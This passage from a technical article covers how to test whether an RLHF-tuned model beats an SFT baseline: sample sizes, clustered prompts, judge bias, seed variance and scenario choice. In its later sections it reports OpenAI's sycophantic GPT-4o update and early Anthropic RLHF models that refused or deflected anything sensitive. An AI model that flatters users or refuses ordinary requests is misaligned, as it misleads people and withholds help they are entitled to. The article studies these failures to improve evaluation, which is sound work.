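| Same prompts for both models, one answer each | 1,760 |
| Separate prompts for each model | 3,530 per model |
| Same prompts, four answers from each model | 880 |
| Same prompts, one vote per prompt instead of reward scores | 3,140 |
| Same prompts, 20 from each scenario, correlation of 0.1 | 5,100 |

Sampling four answers per prompt halves the number of prompts needed but doubles the number of answers the models must generate, so it makes sense when suitable prompts are scarce. The tester should average the four scores for each prompt before calculating the error bar, because treating them as scores from separate prompts would make it too narrow. The row for votes assumes a uniform gain. Comparing by votes takes more prompts because a vote records which answer won but not by how much.

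*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that answer sampling usually added more noise to paired comparisons than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval's 164 problems, two models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 percentage points to reach significance if a tester ignores the pairing and samples one answer per problem. Pairing the results and averaging many answers per problem reduces this to 2 to 4 points. Wang's data all come from tests with right and wrong answers, so a tester using reward scores should first estimate both kinds of noise in a small pilot.

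Lowering the sampling temperature is a poor way to reduce the noise. It changes the policy under test, and Miller shows that it can also increase the variation between prompts. For example, if the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across a set of true-or-false questions, then at temperature zero each chance becomes 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples.

### When prompts are not independent

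Twenty prompts about the same kind of email tell a tester less than twenty unrelated prompts. If each scenario contributes $m$ prompts and the differences within a scenario have a correlation of $\rho$, the number of prompts needed rises by a factor of

$$1+(m-1)\rho.$$

With 20 prompts per scenario and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 2.9, so the test needs about 5,100 prompts instead of 1,760, spread over roughly 256 scenarios. Adding prompts to existing scenarios helps, but at this correlation a test with fewer than about 176 scenarios can't reach 80% power, however many prompts each contains.

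Ignoring this kind of clustering can make results look far more certain than they are. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points when he accounted for the clustering, so the test was about as informative as one with 1,000 independent questions. On MGSM, which repeats the same mathematics problems in several languages, accounting for the clustering made the standard error 1.88 times as large.

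Whether the correction applies depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The same distinction applies to scenarios.

Suppose the differences within each of the five scenarios vary between prompts, with a standard deviation of 1.5 around the averages given earlier. With 200 prompts per scenario, the 95% interval for the equal-weight mean is 0.11 to 0.29, so the RLHF model almost certainly has the higher average reward across these five scenarios. But if they are a sample of many possible scenarios, we have only five data points, −0.5 four times and +3 once. The usual 95% interval for the mean over all possible scenarios then runs from about −1.7 to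 +2.1, even with unlimited prompts in each scenario. That interval is only a rough guide because the sample is so small and lopsided.

The benchmark also affects how much the prompts' weights matter. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tested between 8 and 14 models on each of four benchmarks. They shuffled each model's scores across prompts, which keeps the model's average but breaks any link between different models' scores on the same prompt. Patterns of success and failure across models were more similar from prompt to prompt in the real data than in the shuffled data.

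They then grouped prompts by these patterns and changed the weights. One scheme kept only the most typical prompt from each group, and others gave more weight to typical or to unusual prompts. Some models moved by as many as five places in the ranking. They also drew 100,000 sets of random weights:

| Benchmark | Change in a model's score | Effect on rankings |
|---|---|---|
| ANLI (whether one statement follows from another) | Up to 10% | The top two models swapped places in about half the draws |
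| CNN/Daily Mail (news summaries) | Up to 3% | Almost no pair of models swapped places |

These results are good evidence that a close ranking can depend on the mix of prompts, but they don't show that the prompts came in dependent groups. If some questions are simply harder than others, models will tend to fail the same ones, and the shuffling test will detect this even when the questions are independent. Random weighting is also a standard way to estimate sampling error, called the Bayesian bootstrap. The swaps on ANLI therefore suggest that 1,200 prompts are too few to tell which of the top two models is better, but they don't show that each model would be favoured in half of real uses.

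They also found that on ANLI, similar explanations of the errors predicted which prompts models would fail together, while similar wording did not. One such explanation was that a model could not do the arithmetic. Scenarios that group prompts by topic may therefore miss the skills that cause models to succeed or fail together.

### Variation from judges

Averaging over more prompts reduces the error from a judge's random inconsistency, but not from its systematic preferences. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three language models judge the safety of 141 answers. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements about particular answers accounted for another 16.7%. In his applications to safety and political ideology, the usual standard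 errors were 53% to 70% smaller than standard errors that accounted for the choice of judge and prompt wording. In simulations, the usual confidence intervals contained the true value less often as the number of items grew, because they narrowed around an average that the choice of judge had shifted.

Comparing two models avoids part of this problem, because if a judge is strict with both, its strictness cancels in the difference. Judges can still disagree about how much better one model is. Suppose three judges put the RLHF model's gain at 0.3, 0.1 and −0.1. Their average is 0.1, and the standard error for generalising to other judges is 0.12, even if each judge has scored a million prompts. Using several judges is also fairly cheap. Messing estimates that three judges and three wordings of the instructions would halve the standard error of the safety test at nine times the cost, while a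 design costing 120 times as much would reduce it by only another 5%.

A single judge can also give the same item different scores on repeated runs. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public administration, ran GPT-4o mini ten times on 200 items per task. The 95% intervals for the mean scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about as large as typical gaps between neighbouring models in the ranking. Methods such as the one in *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) put an interval around each score, which helps identify doubtful judgments but doesn't give the uncertainty of an average.

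If all the judges share a bias, adding more of them won't remove it. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) instead proposes correcting the result with a calibration set that both people and the judge have labelled. Suppose the judge picks the RLHF answer in 80% of cases where people prefer it, and picks the SFT answer in 75% of cases where people prefer that one. If $\theta$ is the true win rate, the judge will report

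$$\hat p=0.80\,\theta+0.25\,(1-\theta).$$

Given the two accuracy figures, a reported win rate of 60% implies a true win rate of about 64%. With 1,760 test prompts, the uncorrected interval is 58% to 62%. If each accuracy figure comes from 100 human-labelled cases, the corrected interval is about 52% to 75%. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from these labelled cases, so adding more of them would narrow the interval far more than adding test prompts.

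### Why more prompts cannot replace more training runs

Two training runs with the same data and settings can produce different models. The random seed determines such things as the order of the examples and, in reinforcement learning, which answers the policy samples and learns from. A lucky run may raise scores on nearly every prompt, so the luck doesn't average out as the test gets larger. If each run is scored on the same $n$ independent prompts, the variance of the estimated gain is roughly

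$$\frac{\omega^2}{n}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{RLHF}}^2+\sigma_{\text{SFT}}^2}{nKR}+\frac{\sigma_J^2}{J}+\frac{\tau_{\text{RLHF}}^2+\tau_{\text{SFT}}^2}{R}.$$

$J$ is the number of judges and $\sigma_J^2$ is the variance in the gain they report. $R$ is the number of training runs per method, and $\tau^2$ is the variance in average reward between runs of one method. The last two terms don't contain $n$.

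Suppose the average reward varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1 for each method. With one run of each, the standard error of the gain can't fall below 0.14, larger than the 0.1 gain that 1,760 prompts were supposed to detect. Even with unlimited prompts and a perfect judge, the developer would need about 16 runs of each method for 80% power.

*Why2Speak* (2026) shows that a single training run can mislead. It compares two rewards for reinforcement learning, one for accuracy and one for faithful reasoning, and measures how strongly the trained model's actions depend on its written reasoning. Three runs with the accuracy reward gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110. Each result was statistically significant on its own, but the second had the opposite sign from the other two. Three runs with the faithfulness reward gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. Someone who ran each method once could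 therefore have found either reward ahead.

SFT varies between runs too, so repeating only the RLHF run isn't enough. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the accuracy of three SFT runs that differed only in their seed spanned 7.7 percentage points, more than the effect of any change the study made to the data or training recipe. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found a standard deviation of about 4.3 points over five seeds on its most variable task. In the most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), the same fine-tuning of a small Llama model gave a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed.

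Results from other training setups vary much less between runs. *Correctness vs Efficiency*, a 2026 study of reinforcement learning for programming, reports standard deviations over three seeds of at most about 0.5 points for a 32-billion-parameter model and 0.7 to 1.0 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Its methods ranked in the same order in every run. As the *SuperHF* sweep showed, stability depends heavily on the settings, so a developer has to measure the variation for its own setup.

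Three runs per method still leave a lot of uncertainty. *PRIOR* (2026) compares two SFT starting points for reinforcement learning on questions about images. Over three runs from each, the better starting point averaged 69.58% (standard deviation 0.19 points) and the other 67.47% (1.08 points). The better one led in every run, but a t-test that treats the runs as independent and allows for their unequal spread gives a p-value of about 0.07.

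Repeated runs also allow unfair selection. The best of five runs is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. If the standard deviation is 0.1, a developer who trains RLHF five times, reports the best run and trains SFT once will add about 0.12 to the apparent gain. Zhang and Ranganath suggest using several seeds because PPO often fails to reach the policy that maximises its objective. That is sensible for a product, but a fair comparison should give both methods the same number of runs, choose each method's best run on validation prompts and report the other runs too.

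A developer who can run each method only once should limit the claim to the two models produced. Someone choosing which of them to release doesn't need to know how other runs would have turned out. Claiming that RLHF generally beats SFT does require repeated runs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, advises against claiming even a 2-point accuracy gain from a single seed.

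## How does the choice of scenarios change the conclusion?

The calculations so far use a fixed set of test prompts. Changing the prompts can change the result in three ways, even if both models and the reward model stay the same. The models may write better or worse answers to the new prompts. The reward model may score those answers more or less accurately. The new prompts may also require a different kind of answer, so that behaviour people liked on the old prompts now counts against a model.

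Let $A_s$ be the RLHF model's average reward advantage in scenario $s$, and $G_s$ its advantage in gold reward, by the standards of people in that scenario. The reward model's error is $E_s=A_s-G_s$. Moving from scenario $s$ to scenario $t$ changes the measured advantage by

$$A_t-A_s=(G_t-G_s)+(E_t-E_s).$$

Suppose the RLHF model leads by 1.0 points on emails but only 0.2 on legal questions. Human votes on a sample from each scenario can help explain the drop. If people prefer the RLHF model's answer for 73% of the emails and 55% of the legal questions, the votes agree with the rewards that its advantage is smaller on legal questions. If they prefer it 73% of the time in both, the reward model is underrating the RLHF model's legal answers. The votes also depend on what the raters want. Someone who wants a definite answer and someone who wants a referral to a lawyer may prefer different answers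 from the same pair, so it helps to have some answers rated under both standards.

Reward-model accuracy can vary a lot between prompt sets. In *HAF-RM*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained a separate reward model on each of five public preference sets and tested it on held-out pairs from the same set. With the ordinary loss and the same 7-billion-parameter starting model, accuracy ranged from 56.3% on the Alpaca set to 80.8% on a safety set. Some of that range probably reflects how often labellers would disagree. How well a reward model handled new prompts also depended on its training set. The one trained on the Alpaca set averaged 63.8% on two other chat sets, compared with 78% for reward models trained on those sets. The one trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data averaged about 68% on the other two chat sets, roughly the same as reward models trained on them.

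### One comparison on five test sets

Most early RLHF papers tested models on prompts from the same source as the training prompts, and even InstructGPT's two test sets both came from OpenAI's customers. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, compared SFT, best-of-16 and PPO on five test sets, three of them out-of-distribution. All the models started from LLaMA 7B. For summarisation, the team trained the SFT model on about 120,000 Reddit posts and the reward model on about 64,000 human comparisons. For instruction following, they used existing models from AlpacaFarm, a public project for studying learning from feedback, whose SFT model was trained to imitate answers by text-davinci-003.

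GPT-4 compared each answer with a reference, which was either an existing summary by a person or an answer by text-davinci-003. The resulting win rates ranked the methods as follows:

| Test set | Relation to the training prompts | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | Same source | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT |
| News articles | Different kind of text | Best-of-16, RLHF, SFT |
| AlpacaFarm instructions | New prompts, generated the same way | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT |
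| AlpacaEval | Instructions from a mixture of open data sets | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT |
| Sequential Instructions | Several linked steps in each prompt | RLHF, best-of-16, SFT |

RLHF beat SFT on every test set, but the evidence that it generalised better was much less consistent. The team measured generalisation by how far each model's win rate fell from the in-distribution set to a new one. All three methods lost a similar amount from Reddit to news, and again from AlpacaFarm's instructions to AlpacaEval. RLHF clearly lost less than SFT only on Sequential Instructions, the hardest shift.

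But equal falls in win rate don't imply equal falls in quality. If RLHF drops from 50% to 30% and SFT from 30% to 10%, both lose 20 percentage points, but under the Bradley–Terry formula RLHF loses 0.85 points of reward and SFT loses 1.35. Comparing the two models directly can reveal a difference that the falls in win rate don't show. When GPT-4 compared the models' answers with each other, both RLHF and best-of-16 did about 3.5% better against SFT on AlpacaEval than on AlpacaFarm's instructions.

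The reward model generalised well to news. It ranked 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs correctly, while agreement between human labellers fell by a similar amount, from about 70% to 66%. Best-of-16 also declined no more than SFT did. It should have declined more if both the SFT model's samples and the reward model's choices had become worse, so Kirk and colleagues attribute its decline to the SFT model.

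They did not investigate why best-of-16 beat RLHF on summaries and lost to it on instructions. The training procedures also differed between the two tasks, so the prompts may not be the whole reason. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024), which used AlpacaFarm's data and code, also found PPO ahead of best-of-n on instructions. On simulated win rates, PPO led SFT by 10.1 percentage points on 805 AlpacaFarm test instructions, 5.1 on 100 from LLMBar and 7.5 on 80 from Vicuna. Not much can be concluded from the differences between these leads, because a win rate near 50% on 100 prompts has a standard error of about 5 points and the AlpacaFarm set already includes instructions from Vicuna.

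The ranking of RLHF over SFT on news summaries also rests on GPT-4's judgment. To validate it, Kirk and colleagues had people compare summaries of 25 inputs from each summary set with the references:

| Judge | Reddit: RLHF | Reddit: SFT | News: RLHF | News: SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 40% | 40% | 24% | 8% |
| People | 48% | 40% | 30% | 30% |

RLHF came out ahead only on news in GPT-4's ratings and only on Reddit in human ratings. With 25 inputs, each win rate is uncertain by about 10 points, so neither pattern is reliable. The SFT summariser may also have been weaker than necessary, because the team trained it for one epoch and selected it by validation loss. InstructGPT's developers had found that validation loss predicted human preference less well than reward did.

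In further experiments with OPT, a family of older open models, the team split the Reddit posts by length, sentiment or forum, trained on one part and tested on the other. SFT models scored noticeably lower under a held-out reward model on posts longer than the training posts, but almost the same on posts from other forums. Part of the drop for longer posts could come from prompt constants rather than worse summaries, but these cancel when one compares the methods' drops. On that measure, best-of-16 generalised best and SFT worst.

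### Output diversity

Average reward scores each answer separately, so sixteen copies of one good answer get the same average as sixteen different answers with the same score. Someone who asked for story ideas, though, would have little use for the copies.

Kirk and colleagues measured this loss by sampling 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. They counted distinct word sequences, compared the summaries' meanings using embeddings, and checked how often sentences contradicted or implied one another. RLHF's summaries of the same post were much less varied than SFT's on the first two measures, with no meaningful difference on the third. When they took one summary from each post, RLHF's were still slightly less varied. Best-of-16 showed no loss across posts on the first two measures, so selection by the reward model alone doesn't explain RLHF's loss there.

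A stronger KL penalty reduced both the quality of the summaries and the variety among summaries of the same post, whereas a strong penalty had preserved variety in the *SuperHF* experiments. The team found no meaningful differences in diversity on the instruction task, possibly because the measures suit short texts and RLHF's answers were longer.

For a brainstorming scenario, it makes more sense to score the whole set of answers than to score each one separately. Suppose ten samples from an SFT model include six acceptable answers, each with a different idea, while ten samples from an RLHF model are all acceptable but contain only three different ideas. The RLHF model will probably have the higher average reward, but the SFT model offers twice as many usable ideas.

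### Prompts that reward opposite behaviour

What counts as a good answer can change with the prompt. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected two kinds of preference data for Anthropic's early RLHF paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a model for help and chose the better of two replies at each turn. For harmlessness, the crowdworkers tried to provoke the model and chose the more harmful reply, which became the rejected answer in training.

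Reward models trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data ranked pairs of the other kind much worse than chance. A model that could not distinguish the responses in unfamiliar pairs would be right about half the time, so a score far below that means the learned preference was reversed, as one would expect if the helpfulness data favoured answering a request and the harmlessness data favoured declining it. Training on a mixture largely solved the problem, especially for large reward models. Giving harmlessness ten times as much weight reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% for the smallest model and only 1.5% for the largest.

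The policies were harder to balance between helpfulness and harmlessness. Many of Bai and colleagues' early RLHF models gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed any displeasure. The team thinks that a reply like "I can't answer that" would probably score very well on a provocative prompt, and a model only has to recognise such prompts to produce it. On held-out prompts, one policy's harmlessness scores were near the top of the range found in the preference data, while its helpfulness scores were ordinary. The team concluded that training had overoptimised harmlessness and underoptimised helpfulness.

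The way they collected the data contributed to this, because each harmlessness conversation continued from the more harmful reply. Beyond the first turn, the data therefore gave little guidance on what an excellent reply would be, such as one that explains why the request is harmful. Using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning partly fixed the imbalance.

Whether a model like this beats an SFT baseline on average depends on the share of harmful requests in the test, just as the earlier example depended on the weight given to debugging. Scoring harmful and ordinary requests separately would show the trade-off, but it could still miss needless refusals if all the ordinary requests were about recipes and spreadsheets. The test also needs innocent prompts on sensitive subjects, such as a complaint about a bad day at work.

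The baseline in these experiments was a model fine-tuned to behave as if it had been given a prompt containing helpful, honest and harmless dialogues, rather than an SFT model trained on written examples. The results are therefore better evidence about the conflict between scenarios than about the size of RLHF's lead over SFT.

### Rufus-Air's choice of prompts

The same conflict between breadth and reliability arises when developers choose training prompts. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, describe how Amazon tuned an open base model in eight stages, starting with SFT and ending with RLHF. An open reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored the answers in the last stage. The team considered three sources of prompts and first scored the existing answers in each:

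| Prompt source | Usable pairs | Average score, chosen answers | Average score, rejected answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 53,502 | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 |
| HelpSteer3 | 29,506 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 |
| HH-RLHF | 75,815 | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 |

HelpSteer3 had more diverse tasks than HH-RLHF, and the reward model gave its chosen and rejected answers the most widely separated scores. But in training, reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Chang and colleagues concluded that the reward model couldn't consistently score the policy's answers to such broad and complex instructions. The wide gap on existing pairs was evidently a poor predictor of how reliably the reward model would score new answers.

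The researchers chose the prompts from HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues' data set. Training on the unfiltered set had damaged coding and instruction following, so they first removed examples with missing or degenerate answers. They also excluded prompts with complex constraints or agent tasks, which the reward model couldn't score reliably. They report no scores for these trials, so their account is better evidence for the direction of the findings than for their size.

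To keep answers short, the team added a linear length penalty that lowered the reward of over-long answers only if their raw score was positive. The reward model's zero point is arbitrary, so an over-long answer may go unpenalized because the model gives low scores to every answer to that prompt.

During training, they also tracked reward on prompts from Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark of difficult open-ended requests. The prompts were held out, but the scorer was the same Skywork model that supplied the training reward, so this check can't rule out overoptimisation. The final results are stronger evidence because Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge. It compared each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4:

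| Arena-Hard v2 prompts | Before RLHF | After RLHF | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.1% | 89.1% | 55.0% |
| Creative writing | 38.6% | 53.0% | 60.3% |

The RLHF stage raised the win rates on both hard prompts and creative writing, while the other benchmarks the team monitored moved by at most 1.3 points. The "before RLHF" model had already been through seven training stages, six of them reinforcement learning, so the comparison tests one more training stage, not RLHF against SFT. Rufus-Air beats GLM-4.5-Air, the tuned model released by the base model's developer, by a wide margin on hard prompts. It trails GLM-4.5-Air on creative writing, even though creative writing gained most from RLHF.

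### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it three days after the rollout finished, because it was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations before release, which covered areas such as mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality, generally looked good. People also seemed to like the update in A/B tests, which give the new version to a small share of users and compare their responses, as measured by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two answers, and patterns of use.

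No evaluation in the release process tracked sycophancy. The tests lacked scenarios in which a user wants agreement that may harm them, such as when they are angry, doubtful or about to act on impulse. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable user results. It later acknowledged that it had not paid enough attention to how many people ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

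The A/B tests used real requests from the product's own users, so sampling from the target use wasn't enough. The measure of success was also a problem, because a test that relies on users' approval is unlikely to reveal a fault that comes from optimising for it. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

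OpenAI was comparing an update with the version already in ChatGPT, not with an SFT baseline, and its updates go through both SFT and reinforcement learning. The same gap in testing could still affect a comparison with an SFT baseline, since a more agreeable RLHF model would win the same kinds of votes.

### Choosing the scenarios

A tester should name the intended use before collecting prompts, in terms specific enough to identify the relevant requests, such as "answering a bank's customers in English" rather than "chat." The natural starting point is a random sample of real requests, with near-duplicates removed and a limit on how many come from any one user.

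Random sampling is inefficient for rare but important cases. If 2% of conversations involve a personal crisis, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 20 of them. Under the assumptions of the earlier power calculation, detecting a 0.5-point difference takes about 70 prompts, so a random sample would need about 3,500 conversations to include enough crises. It is more efficient to sample crisis conversations separately and give them a weight of 2% in the overall average. The crisis result should also be reported alongside that average, because a serious loss there would barely affect it.

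The tester should fix the scenarios, weights and scoring instructions before seeing any results. Suppose the two models are equally good in ten scenarios and each estimated difference has a standard error of 0.15. Someone who keeps only the five scenarios most favourable to RLHF will report an average advantage of about 0.11 that doesn't exist. Scenarios added later can still be useful if the tester labels them as additions.

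Test prompts should also stay separate from those used to train the reward model or the policy, or to choose checkpoints. Searching only for identical wording can miss overlap. When Chang and colleagues compared their SFT data with mathematics and science benchmarks, a search for shared eight-word phrases found 26 contaminated pairs. A search by similarity of meaning, followed by manual checks, found another 42. Splitting the data by user, as InstructGPT's developers did, also helps keep the sets separate. A separate in-distribution test set is still useful because it shows whether a weak result on other prompts comes from the distribution shift or also occurs without it.

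Shifted prompts are most informative when they change one thing at a time. Testing a model on prompts that are longer, more technical and in another language can show that it fails, but not which change caused the failure. Even a failure after a single small change may mean only that the SFT examples were too uniform, as in the Sokoban experiments.

Adversarial prompts should include harmful requests, innocent requests that resemble them, and users who press the model to agree with a false or risky claim. In multi-turn tests, two models that hold separate conversations soon face different histories, so their average rewards are no longer comparable. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to two models at once and choose a reply at each turn, so both models always answered the same history. But with this method, a model's own mistakes don't build up over the conversation. To measure that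 buildup, people can judge complete conversations that each model held separately.

For each scenario, the results should include the source and number of prompts, the difference in reward between the models with its uncertainty interval, and the reward model's accuracy on a sample of response pairs judged by people. Readers can then see whether a small advantage occurs where the reward model is reliable or where its accuracy is close to chance.

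### No neutral set

These rules only make the choice of scenarios more orderly. Every list still favours some users over others, and a larger sample won't change that. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first note on the rollback, OpenAI concedes that with 500 million weekly users, "a single default can't capture every preference".

The choice of weights matters much less when all the scenarios give the same ranking. GPT-4 judged RLHF better than SFT on all five of Kirk and colleagues' test sets, so no weighting of those sets puts SFT ahead. Rufus-Air's RLHF stage improved scores on both kinds of Arena-Hard prompt, so any weighting of the two gives a gain of between 6.0 and 14.4 points.

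When scenarios disagree, the tester can show the result under several stated weightings. Rufus-Air and GLM-4.5-Air provide an example with real scores:

| Share of hard prompts | Share of creative writing | Rufus-Air's lead in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | +30.0 points |
| 50% | 50% | +13.4 points |
| 10% | 90% | −3.2 points |

Rufus-Air leads whenever more than about 18% of the prompts are hard. A company that wants a general assistant and one that wants a fiction-writing tool can therefore use the same results and reasonably choose different models. Neither company can learn from this table how the models treat a user in distress, because nobody tested that scenario and it has zero weight in every row. The tester should list untested scenarios next to the weightings.
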